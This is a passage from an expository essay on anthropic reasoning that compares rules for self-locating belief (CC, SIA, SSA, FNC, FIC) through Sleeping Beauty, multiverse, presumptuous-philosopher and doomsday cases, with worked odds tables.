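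With one coin, CC gives 1/2. With two coins, it gives 3/7 if the screen is blank and 1/3 if the screen shows number 2, although the coins are independent. With 40,000 coins, about 10,000 numbers appear each day, and roughly a third of the missing coins landed heads on their first toss. Button and colleagues think Beauty should therefore answer about 1/3. CC gives almost exactly that answer in this case, so under CC the right answer about one coin depends on how many other coins the experimenters toss.

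### Evidence that vanishes in a crowd

In the cases so far, CC changes the odds when it should not, but in others it leaves them unchanged when they should change. Isaacs and colleagues adapt one such case from Ruth Weintraub, whose original involved one person at three different times. In their version, there are certain to be three people. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them sees a red light and two see green. If it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. You see red. You were twice as likely to see red on tails, so the odds should be 2:1 in favour of tails, which is what both SIA and SSA give. CC gives 1:1, because someone sees red either way.

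Dorr and Arntzenius offer a more everyday example. You and twenty friends have booked all the rooms of a 21-room hotel. You remember reading either that all but one of the rooms are red or that only one is, and you think the two equally likely. Everyone picks a room at random, and yours is red. Seeing red should favour the mostly red hotel by 20:1, but CC again gives 1:1, because the hotel is full, so someone has a red room in either case. If you had come alone, CC would have given 20:1, because "someone is in a red room" would then have meant that you were.

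Defenders of the thesis reply that your evidence is more detailed than this. It is that someone is in a red room with exactly this pattern of light, these sounds and these memories, which is about twenty times more probable if there are twenty people in red rooms. This reply restores the sensible answer, but only if the population is small enough that it is very unlikely anyone else has the same experiences.

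To remove that condition, Dorr and Arntzenius describe two theories on which the universe has a vast but finite population. One says that a physical parameter is 34.31 and the other that it is 34.59. Many people measure it with an imperfect instrument. About 1 in 20 of them get 34.31 if the first theory is true, and about 1 in 1,000 if the second is. You get 34.31. Intuitively this is strong evidence for the first theory, on which the proportion of people who get that reading is about 50 times as high.

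The effect of population is easy to calculate if we treat the results as independent and take the evidence to be only that someone gets 34.31. The same number of people make the measurement under each theory.

| People who make the measurement | Odds for the 34.31 theory under CC | Under SIA and SSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50:1 | 50:1 |
| 10 | about 40:1 | 50:1 |
| 100 | about 10:1 | 50:1 |
| 1,000 | about 1.6:1 | 50:1 |
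| 10,000 | about 1.00005:1 | 50:1 |

Adding detail to the evidence only raises the population size at which the problem appears. A result combined with a particular set of memories is much rarer than the result alone, so the population must be far larger before that combination is nearly certain to occur under both theories. Once the population is that large, the measurement has no weight under CC. The same would be true of any other experiment in which someone with your memories is practically certain to observe each possible outcome.

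Dorr and Arntzenius warn that the two kinds of failure reinforce each other. CC first raises the probability of theories with large populations, because more people make any detailed experience more likely to occur, and then provides no way to tell those theories apart by observation. They call the result a "sceptical collapse". James Hartle and Mark Srednicki have proposed a similar rule for cosmology, so the worry extends beyond philosophers' examples.

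### Narrower versions of the thesis

One response is to keep CC but restrict it to certain cases. According to Isaacs and colleagues, Titelbaum's framework allows CC only where no world would contain more than one live centre, whatever you observed. The coloured-papers case meets this condition because Beauty sees each colour on only one day. The three-person case does not, since two people might see the same light, and neither does the two-observer case. For those two cases, Titelbaum looks for an equivalent case that meets the condition, as he did by adding papers to Sleeping Beauty.

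This restriction avoids the counterexamples, but it leaves little that is distinctive about CC, because CC always agrees with SIA in such cases. Isaacs and colleagues also think that Titelbaum's method of finding equivalent cases gives the same results as SIA when applied to their examples with many universes. They acknowledge that he may not welcome this use, because he designed his framework for people whose beliefs change over time, not for priors that nobody has ever held.

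Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, restricts the thesis to cases like a rollercoaster ride. From the start you can see the top of the loop and are certain you will reach it. Learning "I am at the top" when you arrive settles nothing you were unsure about, so it should not affect your beliefs about the world. If you were unsure where you were and then find out, Bradley says you should conditionalise as usual, and your beliefs about the world may change. This version keeps the intuition behind Titelbaum's film example, but it does not support CC in the colour tests, because you are unsure which colour you will see until you look.

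### Defending the double-halfer

Titelbaum (2012) raises another objection, which applies to double-halfers whether or not they accept CC. Suppose the experimenters toss the usual coin on Monday and another fair coin on Tuesday that affects nothing. Beauty wakes and considers whether today's coin lands heads. If she splits the probability of tails evenly between the two days, she gives 1/2 to Monday with heads, 1/4 to Monday with tails and 1/4 to Tuesday. The probability that today's coin lands heads is then 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, which seems embarrassing for a coin she knows to be fair. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.

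In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes accepts that this is a strong objection to double-halfers whose main aim is to match their beliefs to objective chances. His aim is different, because he holds that what you should believe now depends on your present evidence, not on your beliefs at other times or on which past and future people count as you. He argues that, on this view, an odd result about "today's coin" is not very troubling, because the claim is purely about your own position.

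His reply is stronger than that suggests, because "today's coin" does not name the same coin in every case. If Monday's coin lands heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so today's coin must be the one that landed heads. The name depends partly on the outcome, like the name "Beta" in the example of the two universes, and the probability that a coin named in this way landed heads need not be 1/2. Even so, 5/8 is a strange figure to act on.

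Builes also defends double-halfing against the older complaint that Beauty's confidence in heads must rise when she learns that it is Monday, since she has ruled out one of the two tails wakings. The complaint relies on the assumption that she only gains evidence. As Bostrom observed, she also loses some, because "I have not been told that it is Monday" was true in the morning and is now false. Titelbaum and others can still support the complaint with a principle linking beliefs at different times, but Builes rejects such principles unless they follow from rules about a single time.

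His view also leads him to treat one person's repeated wakings the same way as duplicates' wakings. A thirder might want to treat them differently to avoid Meacham's conclusion about the brains in vats. Then, if Beauty thought there was a 1/2 probability that the person who would wake on Tuesday was her, she would have to average the thirder's and halfer's answers and give heads 5/12. She could change that figure by reading about the metaphysics of personal identity.

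These arguments support double-halfing in Sleeping Beauty more than CC in general. The three-person, hotel and parameter cases concern what you should believe at a single moment, given your present evidence, so giving up principles about how beliefs should change over time does not help with them. Builes also argues from the accuracy of beliefs, and that argument depends on how one adds up the errors of several observers.

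### Are purely self-locating probabilities objective?

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) gives a deeper reason to keep self-locating beliefs apart from beliefs about the world. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where or when you are. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, each possible waking time belongs to a different possible world, where biological processes determined when you woke. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty, and ordinary facts about sleep can guide your probabilities.

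Pure self-locating uncertainty is about which centre you occupy within one world. In an example of Elga's, Dr Evil receives a credible message that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, and he wonders whether he is the original. There are physical facts about both the original and the duplicate, but no process put a person called "I" into one body or the other. Adlam concludes that rationality doesn't require any particular division of probability between the two, as long as the numbers obey the laws of probability.

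Adlam considers two ways of resisting this. One is to say that the right probabilities are those that lead to the best bets. She imagines five copies of a person who receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and whose keepers feed them in proportion to their numbers for a year while they sleep. On waking, before they can tell how heavy they are, they each bet on their own number. If every copy's winnings matter equally, they should all bet on 1, since two copies have that number. If winnings matter in proportion to body mass, they should all bet on 10. Once they have decided whose winnings matter and how much, there is nothing left to discover, because the betting probabilities follow from what the copies care about.

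The other way is to appeal to a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to centres that feel the same from the inside. Adlam replies that such principles work for dice and dropped needles because the equal division matches a symmetry in the process that produces the outcome, so a loaded die needs a different division. Pure self-location involves no such process, so there is no symmetry for an equal division to match.

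On this view, evidence and chance may fix the probabilities of whole worlds, but you can divide each world's probability among its centres however you like. Adlam therefore thinks double-halfing is the right answer to Sleeping Beauty, though she does not argue for it in detail. Her view would also weaken Titelbaum's embarrassment argument, because the figure of 5/8 depends on an even split between Monday and Tuesday, which her view does not require.

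Adlam's distinction separates the counterexamples to CC. The hotel case involves only superficial uncertainty, because each guest has a name and a history and was assigned a room at random. The 20:1 odds are as objective as those in any lottery, so CC is wrong there if it takes your evidence to be that someone has a red room. But if the people in the three-person case are indistinguishable until the lights come on, the 2:1 odds rely on your being equally likely to be any of the three, which is the kind of assumption Adlam rejects.

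Adlam's position is hardest to accept in the parameter case. If the universe is so large that many people share your exact memories and get different results, the odds of 50:1 also depend on treating those people as equally likely to be you. Dorr and Arntzenius think losing such evidence would be disastrous, and take this as proof that self-locating information must bear on theories about the world. Adlam argues instead that because these probabilities have no objective basis, some scientific reasoning about multiverses may be unsound.

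## Does the problem go away if you update on everything you remember?

CC goes wrong on colours because "someone sees red" is such weak evidence, but real people have much more evidence than that. You have memories of your childhood and this morning's breakfast, along with many opinions, and very few observers share all of them. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposed updating on all of it. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), takes your evidence to be that someone exists with all of your memories and experiences. "Non-indexical" means that the evidence contains no words such as "I" or "now", so it doesn't include the fact that this someone is you.

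FNC is therefore CC applied to the most detailed description of your evidence. A theory's confirmation factor is the probability that at least one observer fits that description. Neal argues that including everything does no harm. A forecaster predicting tomorrow's weather can ignore the name of her kindergarten teacher, but conditioning on it wouldn't change her forecast, because it is irrelevant. In anthropic puzzles it is unclear which facts are relevant, so he thinks it is safer to use them all.

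Neal's example is an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely. Each subject goes alone into a room, tosses a coin three times and writes down the result. You write down heads, tails, tails. If your evidence is only that some subject wrote this, then n subjects get a weight of 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of them would write it. This makes twenty subjects about 7.4 times as probable as one. Neal objects that you had to write down some sequence, so this particular one shouldn't change your estimate of how many subjects there are. He also argues that your being recruited should favour twenty subjects over one by a factor larger than 7.4, because the experimenters were twenty times as likely to pick you from a fixed pool if they needed twenty people.

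FNC gives the same 20:1 without using any information about which subject is you. Let ε be the tiny chance that a given subject has your age, hair colour, schooling and food preferences. The chance that one of n subjects has all of these and also tosses heads, tails, tails is almost exactly n × ε/8, so the probability of each n is proportional to n.

### From ten observers to a million

The same calculation works for the variant in which every observer tosses her own coin. The real chance of an observer having exactly your memories is too small to calculate with by hand, so suppose it is 1/1,000 for each observer, independently of the other observers and of the coins. Her chance p of having your memories and also seeing red is then 1/2,000.

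Under the coin theory there is one observer, so the factor is p. Under the many-observer theory, the chance that none of the N observers fits is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.0005 and ten observers, this is about 0.004989. Dividing by p gives odds of about 9.98:1 for the many-observer theory, compared with 10:1 under SIA.

To see where the missing 0.02 went, expand the formula:

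1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = Np − [N(N − 1)/2] × p² + smaller terms

The first term, Np, is the expected number of observers who fit your description, which is SIA's factor. The second term corrects for cases where more than one observer fits. Ten observers form 45 pairs, and if both members of a pair fit, both count under SIA as observers you might be, while under FNC it matters only that at least one observer fits. When p is small and N is modest, such coincidences almost never happen and the two rules agree.

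With a million observers, the expected number who fit by coincidence is 500. The chance that none does is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is negligible, so the factor is effectively 1. The odds are therefore 1 ÷ (1/2,000), or 2,000:1, compared with 1,000,000:1 under SIA.

| Number of observers | Expected number who fit | Odds under FNC | Odds under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 9.98:1 | 10:1 |
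| 100 | 0.05 | 97.6:1 | 100:1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 787:1 | 1,000:1 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1,987:1 | 10,000:1 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 2,000:1 | 1,000,000:1 |

The odds level off because a probability can't exceed 1. Once it is practically certain that somebody has your memories and sees red, adding observers barely raises that probability. The ceiling is 1/p, so it is higher for someone with richer memories, whose p is smaller.

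Well below the ceiling, FNC reproduces SIA's results in all the colour variants. With the same 1/1,000 chance of matching memories, it gives the many-observer theory odds of 19.9:1 when all ten see red, 9.98:1 in the even split, 2:1 when only one sees red, and 9.96:1 when a single coin sets everyone's colour. It also nearly eliminates CC's shift towards the many-observer theory whichever colour you see. In the even split, FNC's odds go from 9.96:1 before you look to 9.98:1 after either colour, whereas CC's odds with colour alone go from 1:1 to 2:1. The small shift that remains under FNC matters again below.

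The result is the same in Sleeping Beauty. Titelbaum complained that CC lets a fly in the room affect Beauty's belief about the coin. Neal thinks such details should affect it. The fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate will differ a little too, so her two wakings are never exactly alike. Her exact experiences have two chances to occur if the coin lands tails and one if it lands heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. The post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* defends this analysis, arguing that the usual thirder and halfer arguments misapply probability theory or leave out relevant information.

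Updating on so much detail has a drawback, though, because it makes ordinary experiences strong evidence for a multiverse. Isaacs and colleagues compare a single finite universe with a multiverse of 10¹⁰⁰ such universes, and give the multiverse a prior probability of one in a million. Suppose you then read a 410-page book of random letters. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible books of that format, far more than even the multiverse could contain, so the chance that someone somewhere reads this one is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times greater if there is a multiverse. The odds on the multiverse therefore go from a million to one against to about 10⁹⁴ to one in favour. Reading a history of the Napoleonic wars would have a similar effect, as would eating a sandwich if you noticed enough detail.

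### Why FNC needs no reference class

Unlike SSA, FNC doesn't require you to specify which observers you might have been. It uses only the probability that an observer with your memories exists, which doesn't depend on observers who could not have had those memories.

Neal illustrates this with the theory that bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10²¹ bacteria on Earth for every human. If the reference class is all intelligent beings, SSA divides the theory's odds by about 10²¹, because if the theory were true you would almost certainly have been a bacterium. If you also adopt Bostrom's self-indication assumption, you first multiply the odds by about 10²¹ for the extra observers, and SSA then cancels this increase. FNC makes neither adjustment, because you are not a bacterium and the intelligence of bacteria does not affect whether someone with your memories exists.

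SIA, stated as a count of live centres, also needs no reference class, and in most cases it gives the same numbers. Neal adds a justification. He regards both of Bostrom's assumptions as ad hoc, and he gets their joint result from ordinary conditioning on a fact about what the world contains. If your memories are so rare that no world is likely to hold two people who have them, nearly every surviving world has exactly one live centre, and when every surviving world has exactly one, CC and SIA must give the same answer.

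### A number that should not matter

Adding numbered badges to the even split shows how much of FNC's answer comes from detail that seems irrelevant. Suppose the experimenters give the ten observers badges numbered 1 to 10 at random, and that under the coin theory the lone observer draws one of the same ten badges at random. You see red, and CC gives the many-observer theory a probability of 2/3. You then see that your badge is number 7.

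Under the many-observer theory, somebody certainly wears the 7, and she has an even chance of seeing red, so the factor is 1/2. Under the coin theory, the one observer must both see red and draw the 7, which has probability 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20. The odds become 10:1, and CC's probability for the many-observer theory rises from 2/3 to 10/11. Any other number would have had the same effect. The badge doesn't change the odds under SIA (10:1) or SSA (1:1), because it divides both theories' factors by ten.

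Titelbaum uses a similar device, coloured papers suggested by Kenny Easwaran, for a different purpose. In his theory, ordinary conditionalising fails when someone goes from being certain of a claim to being uncertain of it, as Beauty does with claims about "today". In his "Technicolor Beauty" case, the papers let her replace "today" with "the red paper day", which picks out the same day whenever she uses it. He can then carry her Sunday beliefs directly over to Monday, and the answer is 1/3.

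Neal can reply that memory acts as a badge everybody already wears. If the chance of matching memories is 1/1,000, seeing the 7 moves FNC's odds only from 9.98:1 to 10:1. On his view, the jump from 2/3 to 10/11 comes from pretending that your only evidence is a colour. The drawback of this reply, which Dorr and Arntzenius describe, is that all sorts of intuitively irrelevant details become crucial. The badge also raises a problem for the principle that including an irrelevant fact does no harm. Under CC, the 7 changes the answer, so it must count as relevant. In one sense it is, since ten people are more likely than one to include someone wearing the 7. But you knew before you looked down that the same was true of every number on the badges.

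### Universes large enough to contain your double

Neal roughly estimates how many observers it would take to reach the ceiling with real memories. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and if each one stores a single bit, the number of possible sets of memories has about 30 billion digits. On generous assumptions, the observable universe will produce about 10⁴² observers in its whole history. The whole universe would have to be larger than the observable part by a factor with about 30 billion digits before you could expect to have a duplicate.

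In any smaller universe, FNC treats imperfect measurements as evidence, because someone with your whole biography and your measurement result is more likely to exist if that result is common.

Neal acknowledges that this breaks down past the ceiling. In most theories of cosmic inflation, a very rapid early expansion, the universe is infinite and every possible observer exists infinitely many times. Someone with your memories then exists with probability 1 under any such theory, so your memories are not evidence for one over another. His "interim solution" is to ignore the problem, as everyone does in daily life. He doubts that the difference between an unimaginably vast universe and an infinite one could affect conclusions about our own region, and he thinks a better theory may remove the infinity. He also says that duplicates would be very hard to notice. Even an immortal who followed the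 news from distant regions would have to keep enlarging her memory, and any enlargement greatly increases the size of universe needed to contain another person like her. An infinite universe would also cause problems for ethics, since it is hard to see why anyone should strive for a good outcome here if every outcome happens somewhere.

Dorr and Arntzenius call ignoring such theories "patently unreasonable" and Neal's reasons for it dubious. They have a point. Cosmologists do propose such theories, and Neal would set them aside because his rule cannot handle them, which is no evidence that they are false. The difficulty of noticing duplicates does not help either, because their mere existence takes away the evidential force of ordinary measurements.

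Dorr and Arntzenius consider one last way to avoid reaching the ceiling. Your evidence might include the exact value of some continuous quantity, perhaps in your mental state, so that the probability of anyone sharing it is zero even among infinitely many people. You would then have to conditionalise on propositions with probability zero, and the rules for doing that raise puzzles much like the ones about self-location. They also think this idea greatly overstates how precisely the beliefs of creatures like us can track such a quantity, and they set the idea aside.

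### Does FNC change its mind for no reason?

Stuart Armstrong's post *Anthropics* attacks the rule from another side, by asking what happens as memories accumulate. Suppose it is equally probable that there is one of you or that there are several initially identical copies, who never learn of one another. Each copy then sees her own series of random bits, zeros and ones. Before the first bit, every copy has the same memories. Someone with those memories exists on either theory, so FNC leaves the odds at 1:1. After m bits, the chance that a given copy has seen your sequence is 1/2ᵐ, and the levelling-off formula takes over. For one copy against ten, it gives these figures:

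| Bits each copy remembers | Odds of ten copies against one | Probability of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.00:1 | 66.6% |
| 2 | 3.77:1 | 79.1% |
| 5 | 8.70:1 | 89.7% |
| 10 | 9.96:1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 10.00:1 | 90.9% |

All sequences of the same length change your confidence by the same amount. So before the first bit arrives, you know that you will end up about 91% confident that there are ten copies, but under FNC you should be 50% confident now. Copies who later forget everything except the last bit go back to odds of about 2:1, although they have learned nothing about how many copies there are.

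One reader replied under the post that this is just the Sleeping Beauty problem again, in which a thirder also foresees a change of mind, so FNC is no worse off than other views. Another answered that Beauty's change involves amnesia, while Armstrong's case has no amnesia or duplication before the new information arrives. The second reader is right about the difference, which SIA illustrates by giving 10:1 as soon as ten copies might exist and staying there however many bits they see. But Armstrong does not recommend SIA. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, he argues that SIA has foreseeable shifts of its own and that SSA lets present decisions change the probability of past events. He concludes that anthropic probability is not a coherent concept.

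One can build a better reply from Neal's paper. He warns against thought experiments that rest on fantastic assumptions, and he argues that two wakings with exactly the same experiences may be impossible even in principle. Real copies would diverge within moments. Once they differ by ten bits of detail, the odds can move only 0.04 further. The inconsistency is then too small to affect anyone's conclusions, but FNC still breaks the averaging condition for the same reason as CC.

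### Adding a selection step

Brewer and colleagues agree with Neal about using every memory, but they find FNC's conclusions about extraterrestrial life far too confident. In their example, Alice knows only that she exists and wonders how likely life is to arise on a suitable planet. Her prior is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under FNC, that knowledge alone makes her 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand, which would mean our galaxy has a great many planets with life.

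Their alternative, full indexical conditioning (FIC), adds a second factor:

probability that someone with your memories exists × probability that you are the one selected, given that she exists

The name comes from Neal, who suggested that SSA may appeal to people because they imagine that each person has, besides her memories, a unique "essence" that nobody else could share. He thought such essences mystical. Brewer and colleagues don't rely on essences and instead imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor cannot predict which of them will be the user, so each has a 1/N chance.

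In the even split, with a 1/1,000 chance of matching memories, the many-observer theory has an existence term of about 5/1,000 and a selection term of 1/10, and their product is 1/2,000. Under the coin theory, the existence term is 1/1,000 × 1/2 and the selection term is 1, because there is only one observer to select, so the product is also 1/2,000. The odds are therefore 1:1, as they are under SSA.

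FIC has no ceiling either. If a million observers have separate coins, it is certain that someone fits your description. But only about 500 of the million do, so the chance of selecting someone who does is again 1/2,000 and the odds are still 1:1.

The selection step brings back the reference class, because someone has to decide whom the selection is from. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice does no harm as long as the class is large enough for the question. In the Welsh example, suppose Alice widens her class from the people of Wales and the United States to those of the United Kingdom and North America. Her likelihood changes from the Welsh share of the first population to the Welsh share of the second. But the second share is a product:

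Welsh share of everyone = UK share of everyone × Welsh share of the UK

Alice's birth therefore supports high values of both factors, and she learns the same thing about the Welsh share of the UK whichever larger population she starts from. The class must include at least everyone the question is about. If it contains only Alice, the selection term vanishes and FIC becomes FNC.

This is correct for proportions if the factors are independent in the prior. An appendix to their paper gives the extra term that appears when they are not, as in the two-theory tests. For example, the even split can be extended with 990 bystanders who exist under both theories and never see a colour. The participants are then 10 of 1,000 people under the many-observer theory and 1 of 991 under the coin theory, so their share of the wider class depends on which theory is true. If the selection includes the bystanders,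 the factors (leaving out the chance of matching memories, which cancels) are 5/1,000 for the many-observer theory and 1/2 × 1/991 for the coin theory. Including the bystanders therefore changes the odds from 1:1 to about 9.9:1 in favour of the many-observer theory, even though both classes are large enough for the question.

Neal found the same effect in Sleeping Beauty twenty years earlier. He gives Beauty a companion, the Prince, who wakes on both days however the coin lands. If the reference class is Beauty's wakings, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. Adding the Prince's wakings lowers it to 2/5, and adding everyone else's brings it close to 1/3. FIC gives the same three answers because it uses SSA's selection term. Brewer and colleagues leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work, and that theory would need to determine which of the three classes Beauty should use.

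## Should the number of other observers matter before you look, or after?

SIA and SSA agree on how far seeing a red jacket should shift the odds, but disagree about what the odds should be before you look. A larger population makes the effect of this disagreement easier to see. In *Learning from the fact that you exist*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who prefers SIA, imagines that God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates one person in a red jacket. If it lands tails, God creates one person in a red jacket and a million in blue jackets. You know all this and wake in the dark. Then the lights come on and you see that your jacket is red.

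| Rule | Odds of heads to tails in the dark | Odds after you see red |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1:1,000,001 | 1:1 |
| SSA | 1:1 | 1,000,001:1 |
| CC | 1:1 | 1:1 |

Before you look, you could be any of the observers, of whom there is one if the coin landed heads and 1,000,001 if it landed tails. SIA weights each outcome by the number of observers you could be, so it favours tails by about a million to one, while SSA leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Once you see red, you could be only one observer on either outcome, so SIA returns to 1/2. SSA weights each outcome by the proportion of its observers who see red, which is 1 on heads and 1/1,000,001 on tails, so it now favours heads by about a million to one.

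Anyone who conditionalises and thinks she is equally likely to be each of the people in a given world must be extremely confident about the coin at some point. On heads she is certain to be wearing red, and on tails her chance is 1/1,000,001, so seeing red must multiply the odds of heads by 1,000,001, whatever odds she starts with. Katja Grace makes the same point in *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* about a Sleeping Beauty case with a great many wakings. Beauty must be very sure how the coin landed either before or after she discovers that this is the first waking, so a dislike of extreme confidence is no reason to prefer one rule over another.

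CC is moderate both times, because somebody wears red whichever way the coin lands. But a blue jacket would prove tails, so under CC the light can lower your confidence in heads but never raise it, which again breaks the averaging condition.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a physics case in which SIA strongly favors one theory before anyone runs the experiment. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) describe it in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. T1 implies a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists have no other reason to prefer either theory and are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher who follows SIA tells them not to bother, because T2 is already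 about a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a reductio ad absurdum.

The philosopher's conclusion requires that, for all he knows, he might be one of T2's extra observers. Suppose instead that both theories imply the same number of observers in his situation, and that T2's extra observers all live somewhere recognisably different, like the people in blue jackets. SIA is then neutral between the theories, but SSA favours T1 by a trillion to one if the reference class includes everyone, so a follower of SSA would tell the physicists to cancel the experiment.

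The physicist Ken Olum accepts that the original philosopher is right. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) compares the case with one in which everybody agrees on a single theory that implies many universes, some a trillion times larger than others. You would then almost certainly live in one of the large ones. Olum thinks you should treat the observers in two rival theories the same way you would treat the actual observers in the large and small universes.

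Olum also suggests that perhaps a theory should start with a lower prior the larger the universe it proposes, which would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion. Suppose a crank claims that every planet has an unimaginably large number of copies on "other planes". SIA would multiply the odds of this theory by that number, so you would end up believing it unless its prior was smaller still. A similar problem arises without counting observers. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you refuse, and you still refuse if he offers ten million, so you must find his promise less believable in proportion to its size.

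Bostrom and Ćirković reply that simplicity in science means few independent assumptions, not little matter, and that cosmologists show no preference for small universes. They also change the case so that a penalty on size has no effect. Theories T3 and T4 agree on the size of the cosmos, but observers are a trillion times denser on T4. The philosopher bets on T4, and will win a thousand dollars if he is right or lose ten thousand if he is wrong. The experiment favours T3 and he loses. The result had only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, yet he still gives T3 a probability of just one in a million. He therefore accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment, and Bostrom and Ćirković say he is making a fool of himself.

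The arithmetic makes the philosopher look a little less foolish. He starts at a trillion to one for T4, and the first result divides those odds by a million. A second, independent result of the same quality would bring them to 1:1, and he would turn down a third bet. SIA therefore lets experiments settle the matter, but it requires two extremely reliable ones. The story also begins with a result that the philosopher would have given only about a one-in-a-million chance.

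One could extend Olum's penalty from space to observers, so that T4 starts a trillion times less probable than T3. That would answer the second case, but it would also undo SIA completely. In the jackets case, tails would start with a probability of about 1 in a million, and SIA would raise it to 1/2 while you are in the dark. Seeing that your jacket is red would then make the odds a million to one for heads, as under SSA.

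Another reply, from Adelstein (2024) in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, is that nobody should be certain of SIA, given how much philosophers disagree about it. If the philosopher gives even a 10% chance to a rule on which T1 and T2 are equally likely, his overall probability for T1 is at least 5%, and the experiment is well worth running. This makes the philosopher more sensible, but only because he doubts SIA.

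### Is your existence ordinary evidence?

The main positive argument for SIA is that it treats your existence as evidence. The post *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* argues that you were more likely to exist if there are a million people, just as any particular possible jar is more likely to exist if someone makes a million jars. Suppose one theory says there are ten people in red shirts and a hundred in blue, and another says there are only the ten in red. You see that your shirt is red. The share of people in red is eleven times as large on the second theory, but you were eleven times as likely to exist on the first, so the two theories remain equally probable.

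Adelstein considers the objection that finding a blueberry suggests that blueberries are common nearby, not that the universe is large enough to hold a great many. He answers that your own existence is different, because you would have noticed it wherever you were. Learning that you exist is more like thinking of one particular possible blueberry beforehand and then learning that it is real.

Adelstein supports this with a story about eggs. There are a googolplex of them (a one followed by a googol zeros), and either they all hatch into people or only a few million do. You have hatched. If each potential person had spent a few seconds in her egg thinking about the two theories, hatching would clearly favour the theory that all the eggs hatch. Adelstein argues that those few seconds can't make any difference, so the same reasoning holds for people who never had them, and for the presumptuous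 philosopher.

A critic can object to that step. Somebody who thought inside her egg had evidence at a time when she might still have failed to hatch. The rest of us had no such earlier moment, and the dispute is over whether we were nonetheless at risk of not existing. A commenter under the post objects that SIA treats humanity as a random sample from a set of immaterial souls, which would be an extraordinary claim about the universe. The commenter proposes finding out what process produced you and reasoning from that instead.

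Olum addresses the same question with two experiments that anyone could run. In both, the experimenter flips a coin and puts people from a large pool of volunteers into numbered rooms, ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. In the first experiment she chooses everyone at random. Being chosen then favours tails by 100:1, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to 1:1. In the second she guarantees you a place, so being chosen is no evidence about the coin, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by 100:1. SIA treats coming into existence like being chosen at random, while SSA treats it like having a guaranteed place.

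Olum thinks the random draw is the better model because everyone in the rooms can reason in the same way, whereas the guarantee works only for the person who has it. If the coin lands tails, most of the thousand people had no guarantee, and nothing in the creation story singles you out from them. As Carlsmith acknowledges, defenders of SSA can answer that they hold only that, since you exist, you exist in whichever of these worlds is actual, and that they don't believe anybody reserved a place for you. This avoids the special guarantee, but it amounts to refusing to treat your existence as something that might not have happened.

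### The case for SSA, and the doomsday argument

Some intuitive cases also support SSA. In Bostrom (2001), *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, an incubator creates one observer in cell 1 of a dungeon and then tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops, and on heads it fills cells 2 to 100 as well. Before you know your cell, it seems natural to give heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin landed heads, you have a 1% chance of being in cell 1, and if it landed tails, you are certain to be there. If you then step outside and see the number 1, Bayes's theorem gives tails a probability of 100/101. Each step looks like ordinary reasoning about a ball drawn from an urn that contains either one numbered ball or a hundred.

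Bostrom's second argument is that SSA lets measurements count as evidence even in a universe so large that every possible result is observed by somebody. Dorr and Arntzenius's parameter case illustrates this advantage over CC. SSA has no such advantage over SIA, which gives the same answer as SSA whenever the rival theories imply equal populations.

The reasoning in the incubator leads directly to the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed at length. Bostrom states it as a choice between two theories, that the total number of humans who will ever live is 200 billion or that it is 200 trillion, and assumes that there are no other observers. After considering asteroids, nuclear war and other dangers, you give the smaller figure a probability of 5%. You then take into account that about 60 billion people were born before you.

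| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of your birth rank under SSA | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Posterior under SSA | 98% | 2% |
| Posterior under SIA | 5% | 95% |

Your birth rank is a thousand times more probable if there are only 200 billion humans, so under SSA the odds of early extinction go from 1:19 to 1000:19. Under SIA, you first multiply the odds of the larger population by a thousand because you exist, taking them from 19:1 to 19,000:1. You then divide them by a thousand because of your rank, which returns them to 19:1. Dennis Dieks was the first to resist the argument this way, and Bostrom and Ćirković credit Kopf and colleagues with showing that the two factors cancel exactly. They cancel because only one person has your birth rank on either theory.

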